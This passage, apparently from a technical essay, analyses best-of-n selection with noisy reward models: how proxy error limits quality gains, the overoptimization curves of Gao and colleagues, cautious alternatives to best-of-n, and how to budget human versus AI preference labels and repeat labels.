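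In *AdaBoN*, Raman, Asi and Kale (2026) looked at many prompts and found that the reward-model scores for each one had a mostly smooth distribution, with a few peaks and sometimes a skew. This evidence is indirect because the scores were proxies.

If the error is normal and independent of quality, Q never falls, whatever the distribution of quality. Gui and colleagues show that expected quality then rises with the score at a rate equal to the remaining variance of R at that score divided by the error variance, and neither variance can be negative. With other error distributions, extreme errors can lower Q if they are common enough.

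If a judge tends to mark down good answers, its error is not independent of quality but negatively correlated with it. As long as everything stays jointly normal, the gain is still r × s × a_n with r measured directly, so the correlation only makes r smaller. If the correlation is strong enough to make r negative, every candidate after the first lowers the expected quality of the selected response.

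Errors can also depend on quality in more complicated ways. Gao and colleagues give the example of a reward model that learns from its training data that longer answers are better. That may be true of ordinary answers, but selection then picks answers so long that the extra length doesn't help, and the relation between score and quality breaks down among the answers that get picked.

**Equal error variance.** If this assumption fails, adding candidates can make the winner worse. Suppose there are two equally common kinds of response, both with normal errors. Good ones have quality +1 and an error standard deviation of 1, while bad ones have quality −1 and an error standard deviation of 2. Bad responses make up 21% of those that score 2, 33% of those that score 3, and 94% of those that score 5. To score 5, a good response needs an error of four standard deviations, but a bad one needs only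 three. The share of bad responses keeps rising at higher scores, so with enough candidates the winner will nearly always be bad.

Gui and colleagues proved that, in general, expected quality approaches the level at which the error variance is largest as n grows, even if that level is worse than average. They also simulated this with up to 512 candidates. When errors were largest for the worst responses, quality declined clearly in four of six settings, in one case by 1.9 standard deviations from its peak. In one of the settings where quality declined, the score still ranked 83% of pairs correctly. It seems plausible that reward models make larger errors on strange, low-quality text, so this deserves checking.

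When the error variances differ for a known reason, the Bayesian adjustment corrects for the difference and can change which response wins. Suppose candidate A scores 3 from one label with error variance c = 4, and candidate B scores 2 as the average of four such independent labels. A's expected quality is 3 × 1/5 = 0.6. B's error variance is 1, so its expected quality is 2 × 1/2 = 1.0, and B is the better choice.

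Separate samples from one model are independent once the prompt is fixed, but candidates made by lightly editing a few drafts are not. If 16 candidates consist of four near-copies of each of four drafts, and near-copies have nearly the same quality and score, a_n is about 1.03 instead of the 1.77 for 16 independent candidates.

### The curves of 2022

Gao and colleagues gave the best-known description of how best-of-n declines. They wrote d for sqrt(KL) and found that the gold reward of the selected response followed

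R = d × (α − β × d).

The curve rises from zero, peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. This form was chosen from experiments with up to 1,000 candidates, and it predicted the results well when tested with 60,000. The reward models had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, and α and β changed smoothly with size.

The Gaussian model closely fits this form with α = 1.3 × r × s and β = 0. From n = 2 to n = 64, a_n is between 1.28 and 1.32 times sqrt(KL), so the gain is close to 1.3 × r × s × d. Gao and colleagues connected α with ordinary selection on noise, and attributed β mainly to the reward model's failures on responses unlike its training data.

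In the main experiments, the gold model always labelled the response with the higher gold reward as better, so label noise cannot have caused the decline and repeat labels would not have changed the results.

These experiments used models from the GPT-3 family and treated the scores of a "gold" reward model as the truth, so their values of α and β have no direct use today. KL was also not comparable across methods, since reinforcement learning needed far more of it than best-of-n to reach the same gold reward. The method of checking quality at increasing n, instead of assuming that a better proxy score means a better response, is still useful.

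### Is best-of-n a good way to choose?

If selection can backfire, a more cautious rule might do better. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, argue that best-of-n is not optimal. They assume that true quality lies between zero and a known maximum, and that the reward model has a small mean squared error, ε², on the model's ordinary responses. They compare best-of-n with a better method of answering that the model could in principle imitate. The comparison depends on coverage, which measures how much more likely the better method is than the model to produce a given response, averaged over the better method's responses.

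With too few candidates, the pool may not contain a response as good as the better method's. This loss shrinks roughly as 1/n. With too many, errors in the score cause a larger loss. Best-of-n can make a rare response up to n times more likely, so the mean squared error among the selected responses can reach n × ε², and the resulting loss is about sqrt(n) × ε. The best choice of n gives a loss of order ε^(2/3), while the best possible method achieves order ε. If ε is 0.01 and we ignore constants and logarithms, the best n is about 22 and the loss is 0.046, compared with 0.01 for the best possible method.

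Huang's team also propose a method that reaches the better rate. It gives each response a weight that increases with how far its score exceeds a threshold, then accepts each with probability proportional to its weight. A separate setting controls how cautious the method is, so increasing n cannot lower its guaranteed quality. On grade-school mathematics problems, best-of-n's accuracy rose and then fell as n increased, while the new method's accuracy held up.

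A year later, Sriraman and Block concluded instead that best-of-n with a well-chosen n is optimal up to a logarithmic factor, though under different assumptions. (Block co-wrote both papers.) They measure success by win rate against the model's ordinary responses, and the reward model's error by how often it puts two such responses in the wrong order. Their measure of coverage also differs, counting only the part of the better method's output that is more than M times as likely as under the original model.

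The two results are compatible because they use different measures. Huang's team prove that bad cases exist by constructing problems in which a few rare responses have very large reward errors. Such responses can change an average a lot, but in a win rate each one counts as a single win or loss. Win rate seems a reasonable goal for a chatbot's everyday answers. If one response in a thousand could do serious damage, the average is more appropriate, because a win rate treats a disastrous answer and a slightly worse one alike. Sriraman and Block also note that in Huang's experiments, well-tuned best-of-n mostly did at least as well as the new method, either in quality or in the number of samples it needed.

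In both papers, too large an n can do harm. In Sriraman and Block's bound, the harm grows as n times the pairwise error. As a fix, they propose drawing n candidates and choosing at random among the top n/M, which is the top ten when M = 16 and n = 160. With M fixed at 16, raising n further improves the estimate of where the top sixteenth begins without selecting ever more extreme scores.

Neither paper's bounds are much use when the score is as noisy as in the running example. Multiplying the pairwise error of 35.2% by just three candidates gives more than 1, the highest possible win rate. Huang's bound is also weak because the score's mean squared error is 80% of the variance of quality, even after the best possible rescaling. Both papers' bounds are worst-case guarantees. Under the Gaussian model, the response the score picks from 16 beats a fresh response about 72% of the time, compared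 with 94% for a perfect score.

Soft best-of-n, another cautious rule, picks each candidate with probability proportional to exp(b × score), so b = 0 means a random choice and a very large b means ordinary best-of-n. Aminian and colleagues found, in theory and in experiments, that softening reduces overoptimization, especially when the proxy is poor. If Q rises all the way to the top, softening only loses some of the gain, so it is best used as insurance against cases where Q doesn't. A plain limit on n works about as well. In Gui's 65 cases, one rule limited n only where a separate half of the data showed a problem. It gained an average of 0.9 percentage points over always using 32 candidates, while a soft rule based on ranks gained 0.7. On the six bad cases, both gained about nine points.

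### Letting n vary by prompt

The product r × s differs from prompt to prompt, so a fixed n wastes candidates on some prompts. If all the responses to a prompt are about equally good, drawing 64 of them gains little.

AdaBoN, a method by Raman and colleagues, divides a fixed number of samples among a batch of prompts. It first draws a few responses to each prompt and uses their reward-model scores to estimate that prompt's score distribution. It then assigns the remaining samples one at a time, each to the prompt whose best score it is expected to raise most. This greedy procedure gives the best allocation if the estimates are right, because each extra sample raises the expected maximum by less than the one before, whatever the distribution. Once assigned, the remaining samples can all be generated in parallel.

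The AdaBoN paper gives an example with two prompts, one with a 95% chance of success per sample and the other with a 5% chance. If each prompt gets 25 samples, an average of 1.72 prompts have at least one success. Giving each prompt ten samples, then the remaining 30 to whichever has not yet succeeded, raises the average to 1.87. In tests on 12 combinations of language model and reward model, AdaBoN usually beat an equal split of the same budget and was competitive with equal splits of budgets 20% larger.

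However, AdaBoN maximizes the proxy score, so noise can make a prompt's potential gain look larger than it is. Suppose two prompts both have a score variance of 5, but the first has an s of 1 and an error variance of 4, while the second has an s of 2 and an error variance of 1. AdaBoN would treat them alike. The gain per unit of a_n is s² divided by the standard deviation of the score, which is 0.45 for the first prompt and 1.79 for the second, so a candidate is worth four times as much on the second. To tell the two apart, a developer needs some measure of label noise for each kind of prompt, such as a sample of repeated judgements.

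## What one more label is worth

The expected gain from best-of-n selection is r × s × a_n, and buying labels changes only r. One more label is therefore worth the increase in r it produces, multiplied by s × a_n. A formula gives this increase for labels placed on the candidates themselves, but for labels that train a reward model it has to be measured by experiment. The most relevant recent experiment suggests that returns shrink quickly.

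### Labels on the candidates

Suppose every candidate gets k labels with independent errors, and its score is their average. The error variance is then c × s²/k and the accuracy is r = sqrt(k/(k + c)), so

gain = s × a_n × sqrt(k/(k + c)).

Differentiating with respect to k gives the rate at which the gain grows as every candidate gets more labels:

rate = s × a_n × c / (2 × sqrt(k) × (k + c)^(3/2)).

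The rate falls from the first label onwards. Once k is much larger than c, it is close to s × a_n × c/(2k²), so doubling the number of labels cuts the value of the next one to about a quarter. In the running example, with s = 1 and c = 4, the gains are:

| Labels per candidate (k) | r | Gain at n = 4 | Gain at n = 16 | Gain at n = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.447 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 1.05 |
| 2 | 0.577 | 0.59 | 1.02 | 1.35 |
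| 4 | 0.707 | 0.73 | 1.25 | 1.66 |
| 8 | 0.816 | 0.84 | 1.44 | 1.91 |
| 16 | 0.894 | 0.92 | 1.58 | 2.10 |
| Perfect score | 1 | 1.03 | 1.77 | 2.34 |

With 16 candidates, the second label on each adds 0.23 to the gain, the third adds 0.14 and the ninth adds only 0.03. Giving the candidates 16 labels each, or 256 in all, doubles the gain from giving them a single label each.

A second label is worth most when the labels are moderately noisy. At c = 0.25 it adds only 0.05 × s × a_n, because the first label was already good. At c = 3 it adds 0.13 × s × a_n, which is close to the maximum. At c = 20 it adds 0.08 × s × a_n, because two very noisy labels still make a poor score. The running example is near the maximum, so a second label adds more there than it would at most other noise levels.

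Turning the formula for r around gives the number of labels that a target accuracy requires:

k = c × r²/(1 − r²).

With c = 4, reaching an accuracy of 0.5 takes 1.3 labels per candidate on average, 0.7 takes 3.8, 0.8 takes 7.1 and 0.9 takes 17.

### Trading labels against candidates

Labels and candidates are complements, meaning that more of one makes the other more valuable. In the running example, a second label on every candidate adds 0.13 × a_n, which is 0.13 for 4 candidates, 0.23 for 16 and 0.31 for 64. But with 64 candidates instead of 4, the second round is worth only 2.3 times as much and takes 16 times as many labels.

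Because r and a_n multiply, raising r by 20% has the same effect as raising a_n by 20%. At n = 16, improving r from 0.5 to 0.6 is worth as much as raising a_n from 1.77 to 2.12, which requires about 36 candidates in total. The larger n is, the more candidates it takes to match the gain from extra labels. A second label on every candidate is worth as much as going from 4 candidates to nearly 7, from 16 to 54, or from 64 to about 480.

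With a reward model, the developer pays for labels once but for candidates at every prompt. Suppose each candidate costs $0.001 to generate and score. Generating 20 extra candidates, which gives the same gain as raising r from 0.5 to 0.6, then costs $0.02 per prompt, or $20,000 over a million prompts. The same money would buy 40,000 labels at $0.50 each. Whether that many labels would raise r from 0.5 to 0.6 depends on the learning curve.

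### When to stop buying

Let v be the value in money of raising the chosen response's quality by one unit, and h the price of a label. Under direct scoring, one more label on each of n candidates costs n × h, so it pays as long as

v × s × a_n × (r with k + 1 labels − r with k labels) > n × h.

Each round of labels adds less than the one before, so the buyer can stop at the first round that fails this test.

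Suppose the public agency that wants one very good answer has drawn 20 candidates, for which a_n is 1.87. Suppose also that c is 4, one standard deviation of quality is worth $200 to the agency, and a label costs $0.50, so each round of labels costs $10. The second round is worth $49, the third $29, the fourth $20, the fifth $14, the sixth $11 and the seventh $9, so the agency should stop at six labels per candidate. It can test the number of candidates in the same way. A 21st candidate with six labels would add $3.36 of value and cost $3.00 in labels plus the computation, so 20 was close to the right number.

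Personnel psychologists have used a rule of this kind for decades. Hubert Brogden published a formula in 1949 for the money value of a hiring test, assuming that the value of an employee's work rises in a straight line with the test score. Cronbach and Gleser later subtracted the cost of testing. The result, known as the Brogden-Cronbach-Gleser equation, is

utility = (number hired) × SD_y × r × (average z of those hired) − (number tested) × (cost per applicant).

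SD_y is the standard deviation of job performance in money, which corresponds to v × s. r is the correlation between test score and performance, and z is the test score in standard deviations above the applicants' average. For best-of-n selection, the number hired is one and the average z is a_n. Goebl and Jones also list expected tenure in their software documentation, since the gain from a good hire lasts as long as the person stays. For a published answer, the counterpart of tenure is the number of people who will read it.

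A worked example in *Compensatory versus multiple-hurdle selection simulation* has 500 applicants for 100 jobs, a combined test score with r = 0.419, an average z of 1.40 among those hired, and an SD_y of $60,000. Testing costs $1,000 per applicant. The hires are worth $3.52 million more than 100 applicants chosen at random, or $3.02 million after subtracting the $500,000 cost of testing. On these numbers, raising r by 0.01 is worth about $84,000, so the employer could pay up to $168 more per applicant for that improvement.

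The hardest number to find is usually v, the price put on quality. A developer who doesn't know v can still work out how many candidates one more label is worth, because v cancels out of that ratio.

### How far comparisons can take a reward model

No simple formula connects a reward model's r to M, the number of comparisons in its training data. Aouad and colleagues instead asked what is the most gain that M comparisons can support, whatever learning method the developer uses.

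The model starts with a large pool of possible responses, whose qualities are drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation s. Given a prompt, each response is admissible as an answer with probability p. Raters compare M pairs from the pool before anyone knows the prompt. A selection rule then takes the labels and the admissible responses as input and picks one of those responses. Its gain is the average quality of its picks minus the average quality of the pool. KL here is measured relative to a rule that ignores quality.

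Two limits apply to every such rule. One is the general limit on selection, s × sqrt(2 KL). The other comes from counting. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, and the labels carry no information about the rest, so picking one of those gives average quality. The rule can therefore do no better than the best response that raters have judged and the prompt admits. On average there are at most 2pM of those. The argument that limits a_n to sqrt(2 log n) then limits the gain to s × sqrt(2 log(1 + 2pM)), where the extra 1 covers the option of picking a response that nobody has judged. Together:

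gain ≤ s × sqrt(2 × min(KL, log(1 + 2pM))).

To prove that a rule can come close to this limit, Aouad and colleagues construct one. It spends the comparisons on just sqrt(2M) responses and has every pair of them compared once. If the labels are correct, they reveal the full ranking. When the prompt arrives, the rule takes a random sample of the ranked responses that it admits, with at most exp(KL) in the sample, and picks the highest. Provided p × sqrt(2M) is at least 4, it achieves

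gain ≥ C × s × sqrt(min(KL, log(p × sqrt(2M)))),

where C is a constant that can be taken close to sqrt(2) when both quantities inside the minimum are large. The logarithm of sqrt(M) is half the logarithm of M, so for a fixed p the two bounds end up within a factor of sqrt(2) of each other. The achievable gain is therefore of the order of s × sqrt(min(log M, KL)).

Label noise that follows the Bradley-Terry model does not change the upper bound. With this noise, the constructed rule scores each response by the share of its comparisons that it wins. As M grows, each response is in more comparisons and the noise averages out, so the noise changes C but not how the gain grows with M.

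These results describe very large datasets better than real ones. With p = 1%, M = 300,000 and correct labels, the upper bound is 4.2 × s, but the constructed rule gains only about 1.4 × s because a typical prompt admits about eight of the 774 ranked responses. For noisy labels, the proof also bounds the quality lost to noise. With the running example's Bradley-Terry noise scale of 1.56, that bound is more than 1,000 × s at the same M. The real loss would be far smaller, since each response takes part in 773 comparisons, but the bound is too loose to be useful at this size.

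More fundamentally, the model leaves out the main reason for training a reward model. Qualities in the pool are independent, so a label on one response gives no information about any other, whereas the reward models that Sun and colleagues describe learn from features that responses share. If a few features determined quality, a modest number of comparisons could give accurate scores for responses that no rater had seen, and the limit based on 2pM wouldn't apply. Aouad and colleagues treat p as a rough measure of how well labels carry over between prompts, but a developer has no obvious way to measure p.

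### How n should rise with M

In the formula r × s × a_n, a better score helps at any n. In Aouad and colleagues' bounds, only the smaller of log M and KL counts, so more labels help only while log M is smaller, and more candidates help only while KL is. Real systems probably fall between these two descriptions, with gains that shrink gradually instead of stopping abruptly.

Aouad and colleagues recommend letting the KL budget grow in step with log(pM). For large n, the KL of best-of-n is close to log n − 1, so this means raising n in proportion to M. Matching KL to the lower bound, log(p × sqrt(2M)), would instead mean raising n in proportion to sqrt(M). The two rules differ by a factor of two in how fast KL grows with log M, which is ignored in the theory but makes a large difference to a budget. With 500 times as many comparisons, the first rule gives 500 times as many candidates and the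 second gives about 22 times as many.

They also warn that raising KL faster than log(pM) risks overoptimization. The proxy in their lower bound is each response's expected quality given the labels. With such a score, a larger KL budget can never lower the expected quality of the pick, so their theorems don't include this risk. It arises because real reward models don't reliably match that expected quality. More training data can therefore justify a larger n, but the developer still has to find the right n by measuring quality.

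The slow growth in M is the more important result for a labelling budget. Increasing M 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, multiplies sqrt(log M) by only 1.40. The upper bound's growth also depends on p. If p is 1%, the same increase multiplies the bound by 1.84, because it starts much lower.

### The test with a 70B gold reward model

Aouad and colleagues tested the predicted growth with a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model, Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward, and Qwen3 proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They took 1,000 training prompts from Chatbot Arena data and sampled 600 responses to each from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. They used each response in one pair, which gave 300 comparisons per prompt, and labelled the pairs with the gold model. In the noiseless runs, the labels always favoured the response with the higher gold reward. In the noisy runs, they drew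 the labels from the Bradley-Terry model, which flipped 33.6% of them. The usual conversion gives a c of about 3, so these labels were nearly as noisy as those in the running example.

For testing, they sampled 8,192 responses to each of 128 other prompts. They trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and recorded the highest average gold reward that best-of-n reached with each proxy at any n up to 8,192. They then fitted curves of the form a + b × f(M) to ten such peaks, trying four choices of f. They repeated this with tilting, which is soft best-of-n with all 8,192 responses as candidates.

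The table gives R², the share of the variation in the peaks that each curve accounts for:

| Proxy | Labels | Selection | sqrt(log M) | log M | sqrt(M) | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | noiseless | best-of-n | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6B | noiseless | tilting | 0.991 | 0.988 | 0.795 | 0.564 |
| 0.6B | noisy | best-of-n | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 0.6B | noisy | tilting | 0.947 | 0.949 | 0.767 | 0.527 |
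| 1.7B | noisy | best-of-n | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |
| 1.7B | noisy | tilting | 0.953 | 0.948 | 0.734 | 0.502 |
| 4B | noiseless | tilting | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

In the noiseless runs with best-of-n, sqrt(log M) had an R² of 0.989 for the 1.7B proxy and 0.972 for the 4B proxy.

The experiment clearly rules out growth in proportion to M or sqrt(M), but it is much weaker evidence for sqrt(log M) in particular. Plain log M fits the 0.6B runs about as well, and slightly better when the labels are noisy. Statistical tests separated the two only in the noiseless runs with the larger proxies. They are hard to distinguish because sqrt(log M) is almost a straight line in log M over the range from 600 to 300,000, with an R² of 0.998 when one is fitted to the other at ten evenly spaced points. The table also omits curves that level off at a ceiling, which is the usual shape of a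 learning curve and the one that matters most to a buyer deciding when to stop.

The gains didn't necessarily rise by the same factor of 1.40 as sqrt(log M), because the fitted curves have a free intercept, a. If a is negative, the gain rises by a larger factor.

Aouad and colleagues increased M by adding prompts, always with 300 comparisons each, so the smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest covered 1,000. The curve therefore shows the effect of adding prompts as much as the effect of adding comparisons. Spreading the first 600 comparisons over 600 prompts might well have given a higher starting point. Larger datasets also meant more training. The proxy was trained in one pass with 600 comparisons per parameter update, so the smallest dataset gave one update and the largest gave 500. Some of the improvement at the low end may come from the extra updates.

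The peaks are also somewhat optimistic, because finding the best n required the gold reward. A developer would need more labels to find it, and would get less than the peak if they chose n badly. This matters most for reward models trained on little data, if the quality of the responses they pick peaks at a small n and then falls.

The experiment used no human labels. The noise in the noisy runs was independent and had exactly the form the theory assumes, whereas people also make consistent mistakes. Aouad and colleagues did check whether gold rewards were normally distributed. In their plots for four prompts, all four distributions had a longer tail on the low side, so the logarithmic pattern evidently doesn't depend on quality being exactly normal.

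### An older sweep, and a rule for M

Four years earlier, Gao and colleagues had also varied the amount of training data, with less tidy results. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size barely beat chance. Beyond that point, all of them improved with more data, the larger ones generally faster. Larger models did not need much less data to reach the threshold, though Gao and colleagues noted that other internal results contradicted this. They found no clean relation between data size and the coefficients α and β that describe how gold reward rises and falls with KL.

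The earlier experiment also included the control missing from the newer one. Training for four passes over the same data instead of one made no difference to the gold reward, while one pass over four times as much data raised it substantially. The number of updates therefore did not limit the reward models in that set-up.

If there is a threshold, the first labels have increasing returns, and a small pilot can mislead. A developer who bought 1,000 comparisons and saw no improvement might wrongly conclude that labels were worthless. But the threshold may well be specific to the GPT-3 models of 2022. In Aouad and colleagues' noiseless 0.6B runs, a smooth curve starting at 600 comparisons fits the peaks very closely, which makes a sharp bend at 2,000 unlikely.

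For budgeting, it hardly matters whether the gain follows log M or its square root. With log M, every doubling of the data adds the same amount of quality. With sqrt(log M), the last doubling before 300,000 adds about three quarters as much as the first one after 600. Under both, each doubling costs twice as much as the one before. If the gain is a + b × log M and the reward model will serve T prompts, the next label is worth v × T × b/M, and the developer should stop when that equals h:

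M = b × v × T/h.

The right number of labels is proportional to the number of prompts served. Suppose doubling the dataset raises quality by 0.05, and one unit of quality is worth a cent per answer. Over 100 million answers, a doubling is worth $50,000, which pays for 100,000 new labels at $0.50 each. The developer should keep doubling until the dataset has roughly 100,000 comparisons. A service with a tenth of the traffic should stop near 10,000.

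The logarithm also makes it expensive to get the benefit of extra candidates by buying labels instead. If the gain were strictly proportional to sqrt(log M), a developer with 10,000 comparisons would need about 575,000 to raise the gain by 20%. At $0.50 each, the extra labels would cost about $283,000. Going from 16 candidates to 36 raises the gain by the same amount for $0.02 per prompt, so the labels would be cheaper only for a service that expects more than 14 million prompts. A steeper learning curve would lower that threshold a lot, so it is worth making a first estimate of the curve by training the same model on a quarter, a half and all of the existing data.

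### When more labels add nothing

All of these calculations assume that the next label is as good as the last. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) describe a case where it wasn't. The Skywork AI team collected 40 million preference pairs from public datasets, nearly all with text written by language models, and trained reward models of up to 8 billion parameters on the 26 million pairs they kept after checking. In a test on an early version of the data, adding 12 million unchecked pairs to a small starting set did not improve the model's results on reward-model benchmarks.

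The checking had two stages. In the first, people verified a limited number of pairs, using search engines and AI tools but making the final decisions themselves. AI judges then labelled more pairs, guided by similar examples that people had verified. Each round concentrated on pairs resembling those that the current reward model got wrong. The second stage, which involved no people, used AI judges and two reward models from the first stage to decide which of the remaining pairs to keep.

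After eight rounds of the first stage, the average benchmark score was 72.2 with unchecked data, 74.2 when an AI judge and a reward model checked it without human guidance, and 79.0 with human guidance. Putting back the discarded pairs with their labels reversed raised the score from 79.0 to 83.0. If the discarded labels had been wrong only at random, reversing them would have added little. Evidently many were wrong in a consistent way, and buying more labels of the same kind doesn't correct that.

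Human labels also helped more when people had more support in making them. In a comparison that started from the same reward model, labels from people who saw only the conversation and the two responses raised the average score by 0.4 points. The increase was 1.1 points when people also had guidance on what to look for in each pair, and 3.2 when they could use search and AI tools as well. The three conditions used different sets of pairs, and a preliminary check had found differences of up to 0.6 points between the sets, so the 0.4-point increase could be chance, but the 3.2-point increase is harder to explain that way.

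These benchmark scores mostly measure pairwise accuracy, so they don't convert directly into gains from best-of-n. They still give strong reason to check labels rather than just count them. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on only 290,000 of the checked pairs, 1.8% of the early version, beat the best previous open reward model, which had 70 billion parameters.

### What labels cost

Liu and colleagues estimate that a human-labelled pair costs $0.10 to $0.70. Fewer than 20 annotators spent between 10 seconds and five minutes on each pair, and together produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months. That is roughly 80,000 to 120,000 labels, at a total cost of about $8,000 to $80,000. The estimate is probably low for anyone repeating the work, because some of the paper's authors labelled pairs without pay. At $0.70 a pair, an annotator who spends five minutes on each earns $8.40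 an hour, which is too little to hire a specialist in most countries.

Other recent figures vary widely. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives unsourced rules of thumb: $2 to $5 per human comparison with three annotators per pair, and about a tenth of that for an AI judge. It also recommends discarding pairs with less than 70% agreement, so three annotators would have to be unanimous. If two raters agree 56.4% of the time, as in the running example, three will be unanimous on only 35% of pairs, and the price per usable pair rises to between $6 and $14.

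AI labels have become very cheap. *Human or Synthetic?* (2026) reports costs of $0.0102 per pair for general helpfulness and $0.0194 for summarization, including both generating and labelling the text. Its estimate of the human price is much weaker, because it relies on a 2022 report that crowdworkers had cost at least $60,000 on a different project. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) had people and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 classify TikTok comments as hateful or not. Human labels cost $0.083 each and GPT-5.2's about $0.001, a ratio of nearly 80 to 1. The ratio is more informative than the prices, because judging one short comment is quicker than comparing two long answers.

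Liu and colleagues also work through a $50,000 budget, assuming $0.50 for a human label, $0.05 for an AI label guided by human examples, and $0.01 for an automatic check. They suggest 50,000 human labels, 500,000 guided AI labels and several million automatic checks, but the labels alone would use up the budget. Halving the number of AI labels would pay for 1.25 million checks. They suggest stopping when another million checked pairs adds less than a chosen amount, such as 0.3 points, to the average benchmark score. At $0.01 a pair, that means paying up to about $33,000 per point, and whether a point is worth that much depends on how many prompts the reward model will serve.

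A fair comparison between cheap and expensive labels has to include their noise. Under direct scoring, reaching an accuracy of r costs h × c × r²/(1 − r²) per candidate, where h is the price of a label and c measures its noise, so the label with the lower h × c is the better buy. Liu and colleagues measured how often different annotators agreed with their verified labels. On subjective questions, AI judges working alone agreed 63% of the time, and people without AI tools agreed 76% of the time. Treating every disagreement as a flipped label gives a c of roughly 5.3 for the AI judges and 0.9 for the people. The comparison probably favours people, because people also had the final say on the verified labels. Even so, an AI label is the better buy if it costs less than about a sixth as much as a human label, and at current prices it usually does.

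By the same arithmetic, the public agency with 20 candidates should collect nearly 60 AI labels per candidate at $0.01 each, instead of six human labels at $0.50. This assumes that the labels' errors are independent. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, the reward model checked by AI alone did much worse than the one with human guidance, most likely because AI judges repeat many of the same mistakes, which averaging does not remove. An estimate of c from single labels does not show how much of the error would remain after averaging 60.

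## Repeat labels or new items

With 64 labels, a developer can have 64 candidates judged once each or 16 candidates judged four times each. Published advice on such choices differs because the labels serve different purposes. Plant breeders repeat their measurements, while several machine learning papers recommend a single label per item. The calculations below assume that raters' errors are independent. If raters share errors, a repeat label is worth less.

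### Splitting labels among candidates

Under direct scoring, suppose candidates cost almost nothing to generate and the budget is B labels. If each candidate gets k labels, there are n = B/k candidates, and the gain is still s × a_n × sqrt(k/(k + c)). More labels per candidate raise the accuracy but shrink the pool. For B = 64 in the running example, with s = 1 and c = 4:

| Labels per candidate (k) | Candidates (n) | a_n | r | Gain |
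|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 2.34 | 0.45 | 1.05 |
| 2 | 32 | 2.07 | 0.58 | 1.20 |
| 4 | 16 | 1.77 | 0.71 | 1.25 |
| 8 | 8 | 1.42 | 0.82 | 1.16 |
| 16 | 4 | 1.03 | 0.89 | 0.92 |

Four labels on each of 16 candidates gain 19% more than one label on each of 64. Any number of labels per candidate from 2 to 8 comes within 7% of the best gain. Sixteen labels on each of four candidates is worse than one on each of 64, because choosing among only four candidates gains little even when the score is very accurate.

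To find the best split in general, consider raising k by 1%. This costs 1% of the candidates, which lowers a_n by e(n) percent, where e(n) is the elasticity of a_n with respect to n. It also raises r by c/(2(k + c)) percent. At the best split the two effects cancel:

e(n) = c/(2(k + c)) = (1 − r²)/2.

The elasticity e(n) is about 0.26 at n = 16, 0.20 at n = 32 and 0.16 at n = 64. Solving for k gives k = c × (1/(2e(n)) − 1), which is about 0.9c for 16 candidates, 1.5c for 32 and 2.1c for 64. The corresponding accuracies are 0.69, 0.77 and 0.82, so a developer who buys labels efficiently will stop well before the score is nearly perfect.

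Because the condition involves k only through k/c, the best number of candidates depends only on B/c. If the labels become twice as noisy and the budget doubles, the developer should keep the same number of candidates and give each twice as many labels. The next table shows the best k among powers of two, with the gain in brackets.

| Budget (B) | c = 0.25 | c = 1 | c = 4 | c = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
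| 16 | 1 (1.58) | 1 (1.25) | 2 (0.82) | 2 (0.47) |
| 64 | 1 (2.10) | 2 (1.69) | 4 (1.25) | 8 (0.82) |
| 256 | 1 (2.53) | 2 (2.12) | 8 (1.69) | 16 (1.25) |
| 1,024 | 1 (2.91) | 4 (2.53) | 8 (2.12) | 32 (1.69) |

Repeating labels therefore helps only when the labels are noisy. At B = 64, halving the pool to give every candidate a second label helps only if c is above about 0.8, meaning that two raters agree on fewer than about 69% of random pairs. Where raters agree 80% of the time, as in some recent datasets, one label per candidate is best at every budget in the table.

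A developer who has 64 labels but doesn't know c can use four per candidate, which comes within 7% of the best gain for any c from 1 to 16. At c = 4, four labels per candidate remains best even if generating a candidate costs as much as a label, although the same budget then covers only about 13 candidates.

Plant breeders face the same choice between testing more varieties and planting each variety in more plots. Gauch and Zobel (1996), in *Optimal Replication in Selection Experiments*, worked out how many plots to give each variety to best identify the highest-yielding varieties when cost rises with the total number of plots. Even with the best number of plots per variety, the value of a trial rises only logarithmically with its size. In the c = 4 column above, each fourfold increase in the budget likewise adds about 0.43.

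Silva Filho (2013), in *Optimizing the number of progenies and replications in plant breeding experiments*, compared r with r + 1 plots per breeding line for a fixed total number of plots. For a given heritability (the genetic share of the variance between single plots, equivalent to 1/(1 + c)), adding a plot per line helps only if the breeder keeps fewer than a critical number of lines. Keeping fewer lines therefore favours replication, and best-of-n keeps only one candidate.

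With an AI judge, the budget is computation. *When To Solve, When To Verify* (2025) studies how to divide it between generating more solutions to a problem and having a language model verify each solution more times. It reports that good results usually took at least 32 verifications. By the condition above, k = 32 would be best for 16 to 64 solutions if c were somewhere between 15 and 35. This estimate is rough, because right-or-wrong answers aren't normally distributed and repeated verifications by one model probably share errors. A stronger verifier reached similar results with up to 16 times less computation, so using a better judge may be more effective than adding repeats.

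The candidates don't all need the same number of labels either. *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (2026) uses a standard budget of four evaluations per item on average, but allocates them among the items as results come in.

### Labels that train a reward model

When labels train a reward model, errors on different comparisons partly cancel in the fit. Suppose that the label on an item can depart from the pattern the model is learning for two reasons. The item may be unusual in a way that the model's features don't capture, which affects every label on that item equally and has variance V_item. The rater may also make an error, which is new each time and has variance V_label. The average of k labels then has variance V_item + V_label/k. In a linear regression on M such items, the error variance of the estimates is proportional to this divided by M. With B labels in total, M =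 B/k, so

error ∝ (V_item × k + V_label)/B.

The error grows with k, so one label per item is best. A repeat label averages out only the rater's error, while a label on a new item also averages out the variation between items. If V_item were zero, repeat labels and new items would work equally well.

Repetition can win if a new item costs something besides its label. Let f be the fixed cost of an item and h the price of a label, as before. A given amount of money pays for M items in inverse proportion to f + k × h, so

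error ∝ (V_item + V_label/k) × (f + k × h).

When this is multiplied out, only V_item × k × h and V_label × f/k depend on k. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, which gives

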